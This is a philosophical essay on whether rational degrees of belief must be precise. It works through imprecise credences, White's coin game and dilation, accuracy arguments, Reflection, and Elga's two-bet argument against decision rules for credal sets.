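# Must degrees of belief be precise? The critiques of imprecise credences by Elga, White, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein

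## What imprecise credences are and why people defend them

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard theory of credences, Bayesianism, holds that a perfectly rational person has one exact credence in every claim they consider. Critics think this standard is too demanding. They say that when evidence is thin or conflicting, the right response is an imprecise credence, which is a range such as everything from 0.1 to 0.8.

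Doubts about exact numbers go back at least to the logician George Boole in 1854, and statisticians, economists and engineers now use imprecise probabilities. The philosophical dispute intensified in 2009 and 2010, when three critiques appeared. The philosopher Roger White argued that imprecise credences change in absurd ways in response to new evidence. Elga (2010) argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that no acceptable rule connects imprecise credences to action. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein criticized the habit of avoiding unknown odds, which many theorists use imprecise credences to justify.

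### From one probability function to a set

A probability function assigns a number to every claim. Certain truths get 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate credences. To get from credences to choices, the standard theory uses expected value: multiply each payoff by the credence that it will arrive, then add. In Elga's example, a bet wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 otherwise, and the bettor's credence in rain is 0.2. The expected value is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = $6.80. Refusing is worth nothing, so the bettor should accept. (Here and below, the people in the examples care only about money and value every dollar equally.)

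A person who learns E and nothing else updates by conditionalization, replacing their old credence in X with P(X given E), which equals P(X and E) divided by P(E). For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an even number raises their credence that it landed on six from 1/6 to 1/3.

Defenders of imprecise credences represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The philosopher Isaac Levi named this the credal set. When the person learns E, they drop any function that gave E probability zero and conditionalize the rest on E. People often picture the set as a committee in which each member holds a complete body of precise opinions. The committee decides by unanimous vote, as Carr (2019) puts it in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. If every member gives rain a probability above 0.5, the person is more confident than not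 that it will rain. If the members split, the person has no view on whether rain is more likely than not.

Writing down only the range of the committee's credences for each claim loses information. Take a coin of unknown bias, where the credence in heads and the credence in tails both run from 0 to 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out, the two ranges leave out the fact that every member's credence in heads is exactly 1 minus its credence in tails. The same loss affects how bets are valued. Suppose the range for some claim H is 0.1 to 0.8, so the range for not-H is 0.2 to 0.9. A ticket paying $100 if H is then worth $10 to $80, and a ticket paying $100 if not-H is worth $20 to $90. Adding the ranges suggests that the pair is worth anything from $30 to $170, but every committee member values it at exactly $100. Defenders use this point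 to answer White, whose coin game makes a credence widen whatever one learns.

Updating a set of credences runs into a problem when the set is as wide as possible. Suppose a credence in H covers everything from 0 to 1, and some relevant but inconclusive evidence comes in. The member at 0 stays at 0 and the member at 1 stays at 1, while those in between shift but still fill the whole interval. The range therefore stays the same, however much of this evidence comes in. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as the expected result of modeling complete ignorance, and noted that sets falling slightly short of total ignorance can be updated by evidence without this problem. Susanna Rinard drew the stronger conclusion that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

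### The argument from evidence

The best-known example comes from Elga, who uses it to introduce a view he rejects. A stranger on the street pulls a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? Answers of 54%, 91% and 18% look equally unmotivated. A shortage of evidence does not fully explain this, since hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, yet a credence very near 0.5 is clearly right. In the bag case, there are no statistics and no obvious symmetry to guide the onlooker, and more brainpower or computing power would not help.

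In his 2005 paper *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence*, the philosopher James Joyce gave a more controlled example using urns. Someone is about to draw a ball from an urn, and it may or may not be black. In the first version, half the balls are known to be black. In the second, someone has picked the urn at random from eleven urns with different mixtures. In the third, nothing is known about the mixture. A Bayesian who treats black and white symmetrically has a credence of 0.5 that the ball will be black in all three versions.

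The standard theory can distinguish these situations to some extent. A Bayesian can represent how much evidence stands behind a credence by its resilience, meaning how little the credence moves when new evidence arrives. Suppose each of the eleven urns holds ten balls, with none black in the first, one in the second, and so on up to ten in the last. Someone draws a black ball and puts it back. For the urn known to be half black, the credence that the next ball will be black stays at 0.5, but for the urn picked at random it rises to 0.7, because a black draw makes the urns with more black balls more probable.

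Joyce focuses on the urn of unknown mixture. A Bayesian who spreads credence evenly over the possible mixtures will treat this urn exactly like the one picked at random, as though not knowing how the urn was filled were the same as knowing that a fair lottery had selected it. In a similar case, Joyce objects that a person with credence 0.5 behaves as though something had excluded every other value of the chance, when the person has no evidence about that value. He proposes instead a credal set that contains every probability function the evidence does not exclude.

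In a 2010 defense of imprecise credences, he added a numerical example. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and spreads credence evenly over every possible bias. They must then assign a probability of exactly 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in a hundred tosses. This is slightly more than 1/6, so they must prefer a bet on that outcome to a bet that a fair die lands on one. He used the example to question whether total ignorance about a coin can justify that preference.

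Another problem with the even spread is that it depends on how one describes the question. Jake Chandler's version of this argument, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a real counterpart in climate science, where the time ice spends in a cloud and the rate at which it falls are inversely related. Suppose the time is between 1 and 2 hours, and the rate is 1 divided by the time. Spreading credence evenly over times gives 1/2 to the claim that the ice stays for less than an hour and a half, while spreading it evenly over rates gives 2/3. A large enough credal set can include both distributions, so someone with imprecise credences does not have to choose between them.

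### What exactly the defenders claim

Joyce, Levi and Walley all claim that evidence can require imprecise credences. Joyce calls them "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Walley wrote that beliefs about a claim should be indeterminate when there is little evidence about it, and he counted lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) says that even superhumans should not always have a single probability function. He adds that declining to settle on a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary.

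Saying that imprecise credences are required is stronger than saying that they are permitted, and the critics do not all reject the same claim. Elga rejects even the permission. He argues that no perfectly rational person ever has an imprecise credence, though he leaves open that two rational people with the same evidence might have different precise ones. Carr rejects only the requirement and defends the view that a precise credence is always allowed. An argument that refutes the requirement may not show that imprecise credences are forbidden.

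People also confuse imprecise credence with two other things. One is poor self-knowledge: a person may have a precise credence but be unable to say what it is. Levi compares this to a black box containing a single probability function, where the set of functions is only a list of guesses about which one is inside. (Confusingly, he reserves "imprecise" for this case and calls the state he defends "indeterminate".) Someone with a hidden precise credence should estimate it as well as they can and use that estimate in every decision. Levi thinks someone whose credence is itself imprecise has no such duty and may follow one member of the set today and another tomorrow.

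Imprecise credences differ from ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds that Daniel Ellsberg made famous with an urn example. Ambiguity aversion is a pattern in what people prefer, while an imprecise credence is a state of opinion, which produces no preference without a rule for choosing.

### Three rules for one ticket

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if H is true and nothing otherwise, and a person's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The ticket's expected value then ranges from $10 to $80, depending on which member of the credal set we use to calculate it. How much should the person pay for the ticket?

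Under the worst-case rule, they choose the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest, which makes the ticket worth $10 to them. Under the midpoint rule, they bet as if their credence were the middle of its range, here 0.45, so the ticket is worth $45. The permissive rule allows any option that is best according to at least one member of the set, so at any price between $10 and $80 they may either buy the ticket or refuse it. The main example of a permissive rule is Levi's E-admissibility, though he lets people apply further tests to the options that pass.

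| Price of the ticket | Worst-case rule | Midpoint rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | buy | buy | buy |
| $30 | refuse | buy | either |
| $60 | refuse | refuse | either |
| $90 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The worst-case rule also gives a person different prices for buying and selling the ticket. A seller has to pay out $100 if H is true, so the worst case for a seller comes from the committee member with the highest credence in H, 0.8. A person who will pay at most $10 for the ticket will therefore demand at least $80 to sell it, and at $45 will neither buy nor sell, whereas a Bayesian is always willing to take at least one side of a bet.

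Suppose the person can choose between this ticket and another that pays $100 on an event with a known chance of 0.45. Under the worst-case rule, they choose the ticket with known odds, because its expected value is $45 and the first ticket's lowest expected value is $10. Under the midpoint rule they are indifferent, and the permissive rule allows either choice. The credence is the same in all three cases, so any preference for known odds here comes from the decision rule.

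The permissive rule fits the original motivation best. Someone who follows it may have no preference between the ticket and $45 in cash, and still have none when the cash goes up to $46. This differs from indifference, since an extra dollar would break a tie. The midpoint rule does not allow this, and Elga objects that it therefore defeats the purpose of imprecise credences. If evidence about the stranger's bag cannot fix a credence of exactly 0.45, he finds it odd that the same evidence should fix a price of exactly $45.

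### Does accuracy favor a range?

One direct challenge to the motivation for imprecise credences concerns accuracy rather than betting. Many philosophers, including Joyce, hold that all the rules of rational belief derive from the pursuit of accuracy, where a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. Schoenfield (2017) argues in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that this view cannot support a requirement to have imprecise credences.

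Schoenfield's test case is a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.95. The recommended credence in heads is that whole range. Suppose first that accuracy scores are numbers from 0 to 1, and that the range scores some number r if the coin lands heads. As a precise credence in heads goes from 0 to 1, its score if the coin lands heads rises continuously from 0 to 1, so some precise credence also scores exactly r. If that credence and the range scored differently for tails, one would be more accurate than the other if the coin landed tails and equally accurate if it landed heads. Schoenfield rules this out by assuming that no state obeying the probability laws is ever beaten in this way. So the precise credence is as accurate as the range however the coin lands, and a person who cares only about accuracy cannot be obliged to choose the range over it.

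One might reply that imprecise states should get imprecise accuracy scores. Schoenfield answers this with a second proof, which relies on symmetry. The range is the same for heads and tails, so the imprecise state must be equally accurate whichever way the coin lands. The same is true of a credence of 0.5 in each. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 given heads, it would also be more accurate given tails, which the assumption already rules out. So 0.5 is never less accurate than the range.

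The same proof also shows that the range is never less accurate than 0.5. By the same reasoning, nobody is obliged to have credence 0.5 even in a coin they know to be fair, which almost everyone finds unacceptable. Schoenfield concludes that people who put accuracy first should not even permit these imprecise credences. Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, extend the case to questions with more than two outcomes and find that precise credences are strictly more accurate than many of the imprecise ones a permissive view would allow. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a different argument to find a similar conflict between putting accuracy first and defending imprecise credences, and name Joyce as the philosopher who cannot do both.

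I don't think this refutes imprecise credences in general. Schoenfield proves that, for her coin, the imprecise credence and 0.5 tie in accuracy, which gives no reason to think that 0.5 is the better response to the evidence. The tie is a serious problem for Joyce, who holds that rules of evidence have no authority apart from accuracy. It is much less serious for anyone who thinks that going beyond the evidence is a fault in itself. Schoenfield leaves room for this view, saying that if imprecise credences are rational, an interest in accuracy does not explain why. Others have challenged the scoring. Jason Konek has proposed different ways to measure the accuracy of imprecise states, and Ben Levinstein argues that the problem arises only if a credence is determinately imprecise.

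### Carr's alternative

Carr argues that if any exact number in the toothpaste case would be arbitrary, so would any exact range. Someone who says the right credence is the range from 0.2 to 0.8 has to explain why it isn't 0.2 to 0.80001. A defender of imprecise credences could answer that both ranges are allowed, but then a Bayesian can equally say that several precise credences are allowed. Using the full range from 0 to 1 wherever chances are unknown would leave people with no opinion about nearly everything. The most natural reply is to admit that the boundary is vague and give some members of the set more weight than others. But Carr sees nothing the weights could be except the person's credences about which probability function the evidence supports, and an ordinary Bayesian can have those too.

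Carr proposes that a person can have a precise credence while being uncertain whether it is the right one. This answers Joyce's charge of false information rather well. A person with credence 0.5 in heads can consistently say that they have no idea what the chance is and doubt that it is 0.5, because the number describes their state of mind, not the coin. In the cases of the hundred tosses and the die, the same person can doubt that the evidence favors one bet over the other. Carr also denies that unclear evidence has to produce an unclear attitude. Suppose someone promises to pay £100 to a lecturer who turns up in neon yellow trousers, and the lecturer's trousers are a borderline case. It may be indeterminate whether the promiser has to pay, but it doesn't follow that they have a duty to pay indeterminately.

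Defenders can concede some of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the sharp edges of a credal set as a simplification in a model, and holds that a model should be only as complicated as the job requires. Its stronger reply is that if the weights reduce to one average probability that settles every decision, then no two options are ever incomparable and the Ellsberg choices still come out irrational. Carr does not say which precise credence to have about the stranger's bag, and holds that the view should not specify one. But a person who follows the view must have one. If theirs is 0.45, they buy the toothpaste ticket at $44 and turn it down at $46, even though they doubt that the evidence supports 0.45.

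## White's coin game and the widening of credences

Unlike Carr, Roger White says which precise credence the evidence supports, at least in simple cases. In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), he argues that someone with no more evidence for a claim than against it should have a credence of exactly 1/2. This follows from the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities their evidence supports equally.

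White argues for the principle of indifference from the idea that confidence should follow evidence. Suppose a person's evidence favors neither p nor q over the other. Then nothing supports being more confident in one than in the other, so White concludes that they should be equally confident in both. Defenders of imprecise credences reject this inference. They think a person can be no more confident in either claim without being equally confident in both, just as a person can have no preference between two bets without being indifferent between them. White therefore treats imprecise credence as the main rival to the principle.

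### The mystery square

Many philosophers had already given up the principle of indifference because of cases like the ice in the cloud, where the credence it recommends depends on how the case is described. A commenter on *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), a blog post about White's talk on the subject, raised a simple version of the problem. Suppose someone has no idea about p, about "p and q", or about "p and not q", and gives each a credence of 1/2. The last two cannot both be true, and p is true exactly when one of them is, so the credence in p should be the sum of their credences, which is 1. The blogger suggested giving "p and q" only 1/4 because p and q are more basic, but it is often unclear which claims are basic.

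White's own example is a mystery square, known only to be at most two feet wide. If the evidence supports a width under one foot as much as a width over one foot, each should get a credence of 1/2. But the area is between 0 and 4 square feet, and if the evidence supports each of the four one-square-foot intervals equally, each should get 1/4. The width is under one foot exactly when the area is under one square foot, so the same possibility gets both 1/2 and 1/4.

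White replies that the contradiction arises before anyone assigns a credence. The first judgment is that the evidence supports an area under 1 exactly as well as an area between 1 and 4. The second is that it supports an area under 1 exactly as well as an area between 1 and 2. Together, they imply that the evidence supports "between 1 and 2" as strongly as "between 1 and 4", which is absurd, because the second range includes the first and much more. One of the judgments must be wrong, and White thinks the principle of indifference is not at fault.

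This reply assumes that if A is as well supported as B, and B as well supported as C, then A is as well supported as C. That is true if "as well supported" means that the evidence supports both to the same degree, but it can fail if the phrase also covers cases where the evidence is too thin to compare them. A defender of imprecise credences will say that the mystery square is such a case, so the example does not decide between the two views. White needs a separate argument against imprecision, and the coin game provides it.

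### How the game works

Jack knows whether p is true, and Mark has no idea. Jack takes a coin that Mark knows to be fair and paints over it so that Mark cannot tell heads from tails. He then writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, telling Mark that the true one is on the heads side. He tosses the coin and it lands with "p" facing up. (The names come from Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, a 2012 paper that defends White's conclusion.)

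Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true. White argues that five claims about Mark cannot all hold:

1. Before the toss, Mark's credence in p is the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. Before the toss, his credence in heads is 1/2.
3. After the toss, his credence in p is the same as his credence in heads.
4. The toss does not change his credence in p.
5. The toss does not change his credence in heads.

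Claims 2 and 5 imply that Mark's credence in heads is still 1/2 after the toss. Claim 3 then implies that his credence in p is also 1/2, and claim 4 implies that it was already 1/2 before the toss, which contradicts claim 1. Nobody in the debate disputes claims 2 and 3. White rejects claim 1, and Joyce rejects claim 5.

Claim 4 is hard to give up, since seeing a fair coin land on "p" seems to give Mark no evidence about whether p is true. Topey adds that if Mark's credence in p narrowed to 1/2 when he saw "p", it would also narrow to 1/2 when he saw "not p". If Mark knows in advance that his credence will rationally become 1/2 either way, it is hard to see why it should not be 1/2 from the start.

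Conditionalization keeps claim 4 and breaks claim 5. Take one member of Mark's credal set and let x be the credence it gives to p. The coin is fair and the toss does not depend on p, so this member gives x/2 to "p and heads" and (1 − x)/2 to "not p and tails". These are the two ways for "p iff heads" to be true, and together they have probability 1/2. So

P(heads given "p iff heads") = (x/2) ÷ (1/2) = x = P(p).

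If the coin lands on "not p", Mark learns that it landed heads if and only if p is false, and the same calculation gives 1 − x. For a member with a credence of 0.8 in p, the first calculation is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 and the second is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

| Member's credence in p | Credence in heads before the toss | After seeing "p" | After seeing "not p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
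| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Before the toss, every member assigns heads a probability of 1/2. Once Mark sees how the coin landed, the probabilities they assign to heads are spread as widely as those they assign to p, so his credence in heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. This widening, called dilation, happens whichever side he sees.

### Which credences does the game threaten?

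Rinard holds that nobody should have a credence of [0, 1], because someone who has one can never learn from inconclusive evidence. Ruling out such credences does not help much against White's argument, because he uses that range only for simplicity. If Mark's credence in p is [0.4, 0.6], his credence in heads still widens from 0.5 to [0.4, 0.6] whichever side comes up.

A range entirely on one side of 1/2 behaves differently. If Mark's credence in p is [0.6, 0.8], his credence in heads becomes [0.6, 0.8] when he sees "p" and [0.2, 0.4] when he sees "not p". Similarly, if his credence in p is precisely 0.7, seeing "p" makes heads more likely and seeing "not p" makes it less likely. Claim 5 is false for that precise credence too, and nobody finds this odd.

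The coin game does not show that everyone's credence in p should be 1/2. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* first presented it as an argument for 1/2, but an added correction says it shows only that the credence should not be imprecise. Some other precise value might be right, depending on what p is. To reach 1/2, White also needs the principle of indifference.

White also attributes the Chance Grounding Thesis to defenders of imprecise credences. According to this thesis, only known chances can justify precise credences, and otherwise a credence should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. This is stronger than the coin game requires. It also fits badly with Elga's example of the number of people born in 1984, where a precise credence seems right although nobody has measured a chance. Someone who rejects the thesis and has imprecise credences only in cases like the stranger's bag still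 faces dilation whenever the range for p has 1/2 strictly inside it.

### Can a fair coin stop looking fair?

White's most direct objection is that Mark knows the coin is fair. David Lewis held that a person who knows the chance of an outcome should have a credence equal to that chance, unless they have more direct evidence about the outcome. Mark has seen which side landed up, but he cannot tell whether it is heads. One commenter on the blog post compared this to tossing a coin and covering it before looking.

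The comparison is good only if Mark learns nothing from the writing about how the coin landed. If p were "Paris is in France", he would know on seeing "p" that the coin had landed heads, and its fairness would no longer matter. If his credence in p were 0.8, his credence in heads should become 0.8 when he sees "p". White can accept both cases and say that Mark's case is different because he has no evidence about p.

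Joyce replies that having no evidence about p is not the same as knowing that the writing is irrelevant to heads. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* quotes the passage of Joyce's 2010 paper that distinguishes two ways for one event to be uninformative about another. The events may be independent, so that learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, or they may be in what Joyce calls an "unknown interaction". Mark treats heads as independent of what he sees only if every member of his credal set keeps heads at 1/2 after the toss. As the table shows, only members with a credence of exactly 1/2 in p do that. Joyce has the better of the argument here, because claim 5 already contains the answer that the principle of indifference gives.

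Dilation is easier to accept in an example of Walley's that Pedersen and Wheeler describe. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way, from always matching it to always being the opposite. Each toss has a 1/2 chance of heads, while the probability of two heads could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. A person who learns that the second toss landed heads divides this range by 1/2, the probability of that result, so their credence that the first toss landed heads widens from 1/2 to the range from 0 to 1. This widening seems quite natural, since they don't know whether the second toss copies or reverses the first.

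Pedersen and Wheeler build on work by the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman to show that dilation occurs only when members of the set disagree in this way, with some treating the evidence as favoring the claim and others treating it as counting against it. If every member treats the claim and the evidence as independent, there is no dilation.

Pedersen and Wheeler argue that White and Joyce are each half right. Evidence can leave a credal set's range for a claim unchanged even though individual members of the set assign the claim new probabilities. They call such evidence epistemically irrelevant. They propose that what Mark sees is not independent of heads, as Joyce says, but is irrelevant to his estimate of heads, as White says. This combination is hard to get by conditionalizing each member. Mark's credence in heads starts as a single point, so it can stay unchanged only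 if every member stays at 1/2, and then heads and what he sees are independent after all. Pedersen and Wheeler hold that a person's credence should not widen when they update on evidence they know to be irrelevant, which looks like a change to the updating rule. Henry Kyburg had already proposed something similar. He avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, and his theory conflicts with conditionalization as a result.

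Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum, in *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015), argue that intuitions about the coin game are unreliable because Mark learns an "if and only if" claim, and such claims have surprising effects on precise credences too. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in one claim and 0.8 in another, and treats them as independent. They then learn that either both are true or both are false. Their credence was 0.48 that both are true and 0.08 that both are false, so their new credence in each claim is 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86. This is higher than either original credence, although they have learned only that the two claims go together. The example weakens any argument that rests on how odd dilation feels, but it does not answer White's argument from a general principle.

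### Reflection

According to the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, a person's present credence should match the credence they expect to reach later by rational learning. The principle has exceptions, such as when someone expects to be drunk or to forget things, but Mark expects only to learn. Before the toss, he knows that his credence in heads will be [0, 1] whichever side comes up, so Reflection requires it to be [0, 1] already. White considers this absurd, because Mark knows the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet.

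Joyce answers that Mark does not know which credence he will have, because the two outcomes lead to different credal sets. If the coin lands on "p", the functions in his set that gave p a high probability will give heads a high probability. If it lands on "not p", the functions that gave p a low probability will give heads a high one. Joyce calls the resulting beliefs "complementary" and says that there is "no single belief state for heads" that Mark will be in whichever way the coin lands. The range of probabilities for heads is the same in both cases, but, as with the two tickets on H and not-H, the range leaves out part of what the set contains.

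Topey agrees that the two credal sets are different but denies that the difference matters. In his example, Mark got drunk at his own party and cannot remember who was there. A friend is going to tell him either that Amanda was there if and only if Becky was, or that Amanda was there if and only if Carl was. Topey sets the numbers so that Mark's credence that Amanda came will be 0.5 in either case. Mark's other beliefs will differ, since he will link Amanda's attendance to Becky's in one case and to Carl's in the other. Even so, Topey says, Mark's credence that Amanda came should plainly be 0.5 now. If any difference in a person's later beliefs could block Reflection, the principle would almost never apply.

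That is a good reason to ignore most differences, but the party example involves only precise credences, for which two versions of Reflection give the same answer. The coin game violates the version that compares ranges but satisfies the version that applies to each member of the set separately. If a member assigns 0.8 to p, its later credence in heads will be 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which averages to 0.5. The average is also 0.5 for every other member. A defender of imprecise credences can accept the second version and reject the first, since the party example doesn't favor either.

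Topey's second argument starts from Joyce's claim that Mark's credence in heads after seeing "p" differs from his credence in heads after seeing "not p". The first is the same as his credence in p, and the second as his credence in not-p. Since the toss changes neither, Mark's credence in p must have differed from his credence in not-p from the start. But he had no evidence for either, and Topey thinks it absurd that identical evidence should justify different credences.

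Joyce could say that the two credences differ because p and not-p can never be true together. Topey points out that the same is true of heads and tails, yet everyone agrees that a person can have the same credence in both. He doubts that any other reasonable condition would distinguish the two cases. But a fairly simple one does, namely that two credences are the same when every member of the set gives both claims the same number. Heads and tails meet this condition before the toss, because every member gives each of them 0.5. The claims p and not-p don't, because a member that gives one 0.8 gives the other 0.2. The set as a whole is still symmetric between p and not-p, since for each member that gives p more than 0.5, another gives not-p the same number.

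So Joyce's answer holds up, but defenders who give it must accept that equal evidence for two claims calls for an even-handed credal set, and not always for the same credence in both. Topey thinks they must either reject Reflection or explain why Mark's credence in p should be precise when other credences need not be. He reports one such explanation, which Scott Sturgeon suggested but did not fully endorse. Where the evidence is perfectly symmetrical around one value, as it is between p and not-p, the principle of indifference could reduce the range to that value. This would leave imprecise credences for messier cases such as the stranger's bag.

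### Losing money on a fair coin

White also objects that dilation leads to bad bets. Suppose Mark plays the game many times, with a different p each time, and can bet on heads after seeing how the coin landed. In one series he risks $2 to win $1. About half the coins land heads, so if he always accepts, he loses an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 per toss. In another series he risks $1 to win $2, and if he always refuses, he misses out on an average of $0.50 per toss. Someone who kept a credence of 1/2 in heads would refuse the first bet and accept the second.

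Mark's choices depend on his decision rule. Under the midpoint rule, he bets as if his credence were still 0.5 and makes neither mistake. Under the worst-case rule, he avoids the losing bet but also refuses the winning one. The permissive rule allows both mistakes without requiring either. The objection is therefore partly about how to act on imprecise credences, which is Elga's subject.

Mark could also plan, before each toss, to accept the second bet whatever the coin shows. This plan has an expected value of $0.50 under every credence function in his set, and if he keeps to it, he does as well as someone with a precise credence. But once he sees "p", the bet has an expected value of 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.40 under a function that gives p a credence of 0.2. Under the worst-case rule, he will want to abandon the plan, and may even pay not to see the coin.

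### A million coins

White's objection is harder to answer when there are many coins. Suppose Mark has a million of them, each painted with a different claim on one side and its negation on the other. The claims are unrelated, and his credence in each is [0.4, 0.6]. Before the tosses, he is practically certain that between 49% and 51% of the coins will land heads. After he has looked at them all, his credence that any given coin landed heads is [0.4, 0.6]. Yet it is hard to believe that looking at writing he cannot interpret should change his view that about half of them landed heads.

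Whether it changes that view depends on which credence functions are in his credal set. Under a function that gives every claim 0.6, the probability of heads is now 60% for each coin showing a claim and 40% for each coin showing a negation. About half the coins show each, so the expected number of heads is still about 500,000. But if the set includes every combination of credences between 0.4 and 0.6, one function gives 0.6 to every claim that landed face up and 0.4 to all the others. The expected number of heads is 600,000 under that function and 400,000 under the one with those two values swapped. Mark is therefore no longer confident that about half the coins landed heads.

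This is considerably worse than losing an opinion about one coin. Mark cannot use the tosses to rule out the extreme members of the set, because every member gave the pattern he saw the same probability. He could exclude them from the start, but if he has no evidence about a million unrelated claims, it is not clear what would justify doing so. A defender who wants to keep the ordinary confidence that about half of many fair coins land heads needs some limit on which combinations of credences belong in the set, and the complementary beliefs that answer the Reflection argument do not provide one.

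### Would giving up credal sets help?

Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that dropping sets of probability functions and representing thin evidence in some other way would not be enough to avoid dilation. They show that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to lose opinions as they gain evidence.

The problem in White's coin game arises even without numerical credences. Suppose Mark thinks heads and tails are equally likely and has no opinion about how likely p is compared with not-p. He then learns that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true. He must now compare heads with tails the same way he compares p with not-p, so he must either form an opinion about p on the basis of a fair coin toss or give up his opinion about heads. He could avoid this choice only if he had already had an opinion about p, as White thinks he should have.

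## Elga's two bets and the search for a decision rule

Whether Mark loses money in White's coin game depends on how he turns his credences into choices. Elga argues that someone with imprecise credences has no acceptable way of doing this. If a perfectly rational person could have such credences, some rule would determine what that person may choose. Elga rejects each of the candidate rules.

### The two bets

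A bookmaker offers someone two bets on a claim H, say that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The bookmaker offers Bet A first, then Bet B immediately after the person decides about Bet A. The person knows all this in advance and is sure that their opinion about H won't change.

Anyone who takes both bets wins one and loses the other, for a certain profit of $5, while anyone who refuses both gets nothing. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will take at least one. He doesn't say that everyone should take both, since a person who is nearly certain of rain will expect more from Bet B alone.

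A person with a precise credence in H will always find at least one of the bets worth taking. If that credence is x, the expected value of Bet A is 15(1 − x) − 10x = 15 − 25x, which is positive when x is below 0.6. The expected value of Bet B is 15x − 10(1 − x) = 25x − 10, which is positive when x is above 0.4. Every value of x meets at least one of these conditions.

Now suppose the person's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet has a positive expected value under some members of the credal set and a negative one under others, so each seems optional when considered alone.

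### Elga's process of elimination

Under the permissive rule, the person may refuse Bet A because it has a negative expected value under the member at 0.8, and may then refuse Bet B because it has a negative expected value under the member at 0.1. Elga thinks it absurd to allow this, so he rejects the rules of Levi, Walley and the statistician I. J. Good. Levi had already considered a similar case and accepted the result. He thought making people choose by the same probability function every time would impose "an excessive rigidity" on their judgments.

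The midpoint rule gives the right answer here, since both bets are worth taking at a credence of 0.45. But Elga rejects it because it sets an exact price for every ticket. He wants a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves Bet B optional when it is the only bet on offer. He considers three proposals, which he calls Narrow, Plan and Sequence.

According to Narrow, acting on an imprecise credence makes it more precise. A person who refuses Bet A drops the members that favored it, so their credence in H narrows to the range from 0.6 to 0.8, and they then want Bet B. Elga objects that the rule changes people's opinions without new evidence. Suppose someone's credence in rain is imprecise enough that they may wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. Under Narrow, they become confident of rain if they put on the poncho and confident of dry weather if they put on the jacket, though they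 know their clothes have nothing to do with the weather.

Plan does not change the person's beliefs. Someone who refuses Bet A must at the same time form a plan to take Bet B, and then carry it out. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. In one situation, she has refused Bet A and is considering Bet B. In the other, Bet B is the only bet she is offered. Plan allows her to refuse Bet B in the second situation but not in the first. Her beliefs about rain and the amounts she can win or lose are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both. If breaking a plan does not bother Sally, he sees no more reason for a rule against breaking plans than for a rule against breaking mirrors. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, disagree, because people who stick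 to their plans sometimes do better by their own standards.

Sequence allows each refusal but counts the two together as irrational. Elga gives the same reply. Refusing Bet B completes an irrational sequence if Sally has already refused Bet A, but not if nobody offered her Bet A. Sequence therefore also treats the two situations differently, although they don't differ in any way Sally cares about.

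### The errata

Elga (2012) later published three corrections in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. In one, he withdraws his original claim that the worst-case rule can also lead someone to refuse both bets. He credits the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld, who had pressed the point by email, and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, who found the mistake independently. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich (2014) defend the worst-case rule against Elga's argument.

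The worst-case rule does reject each bet when it is the only one on offer. But a person who knows that both are coming can work backward from the second choice. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, does the calculation for a credence from 0.1 to 0.8:

| First choice | Second choice | Lowest expected value of the two choices together |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | Take B | $5 |
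| Take A | Refuse B | 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 10 = −$5 |
| Refuse A | Take B | 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 10 = −$7.50 |
| Refuse A | Refuse B | $0 |

If the person takes Bet A, they will also take Bet B, because $5 is better than −$5. If they refuse Bet A, they will refuse Bet B too, because $0 is better than −$7.50. The first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so they take both bets.

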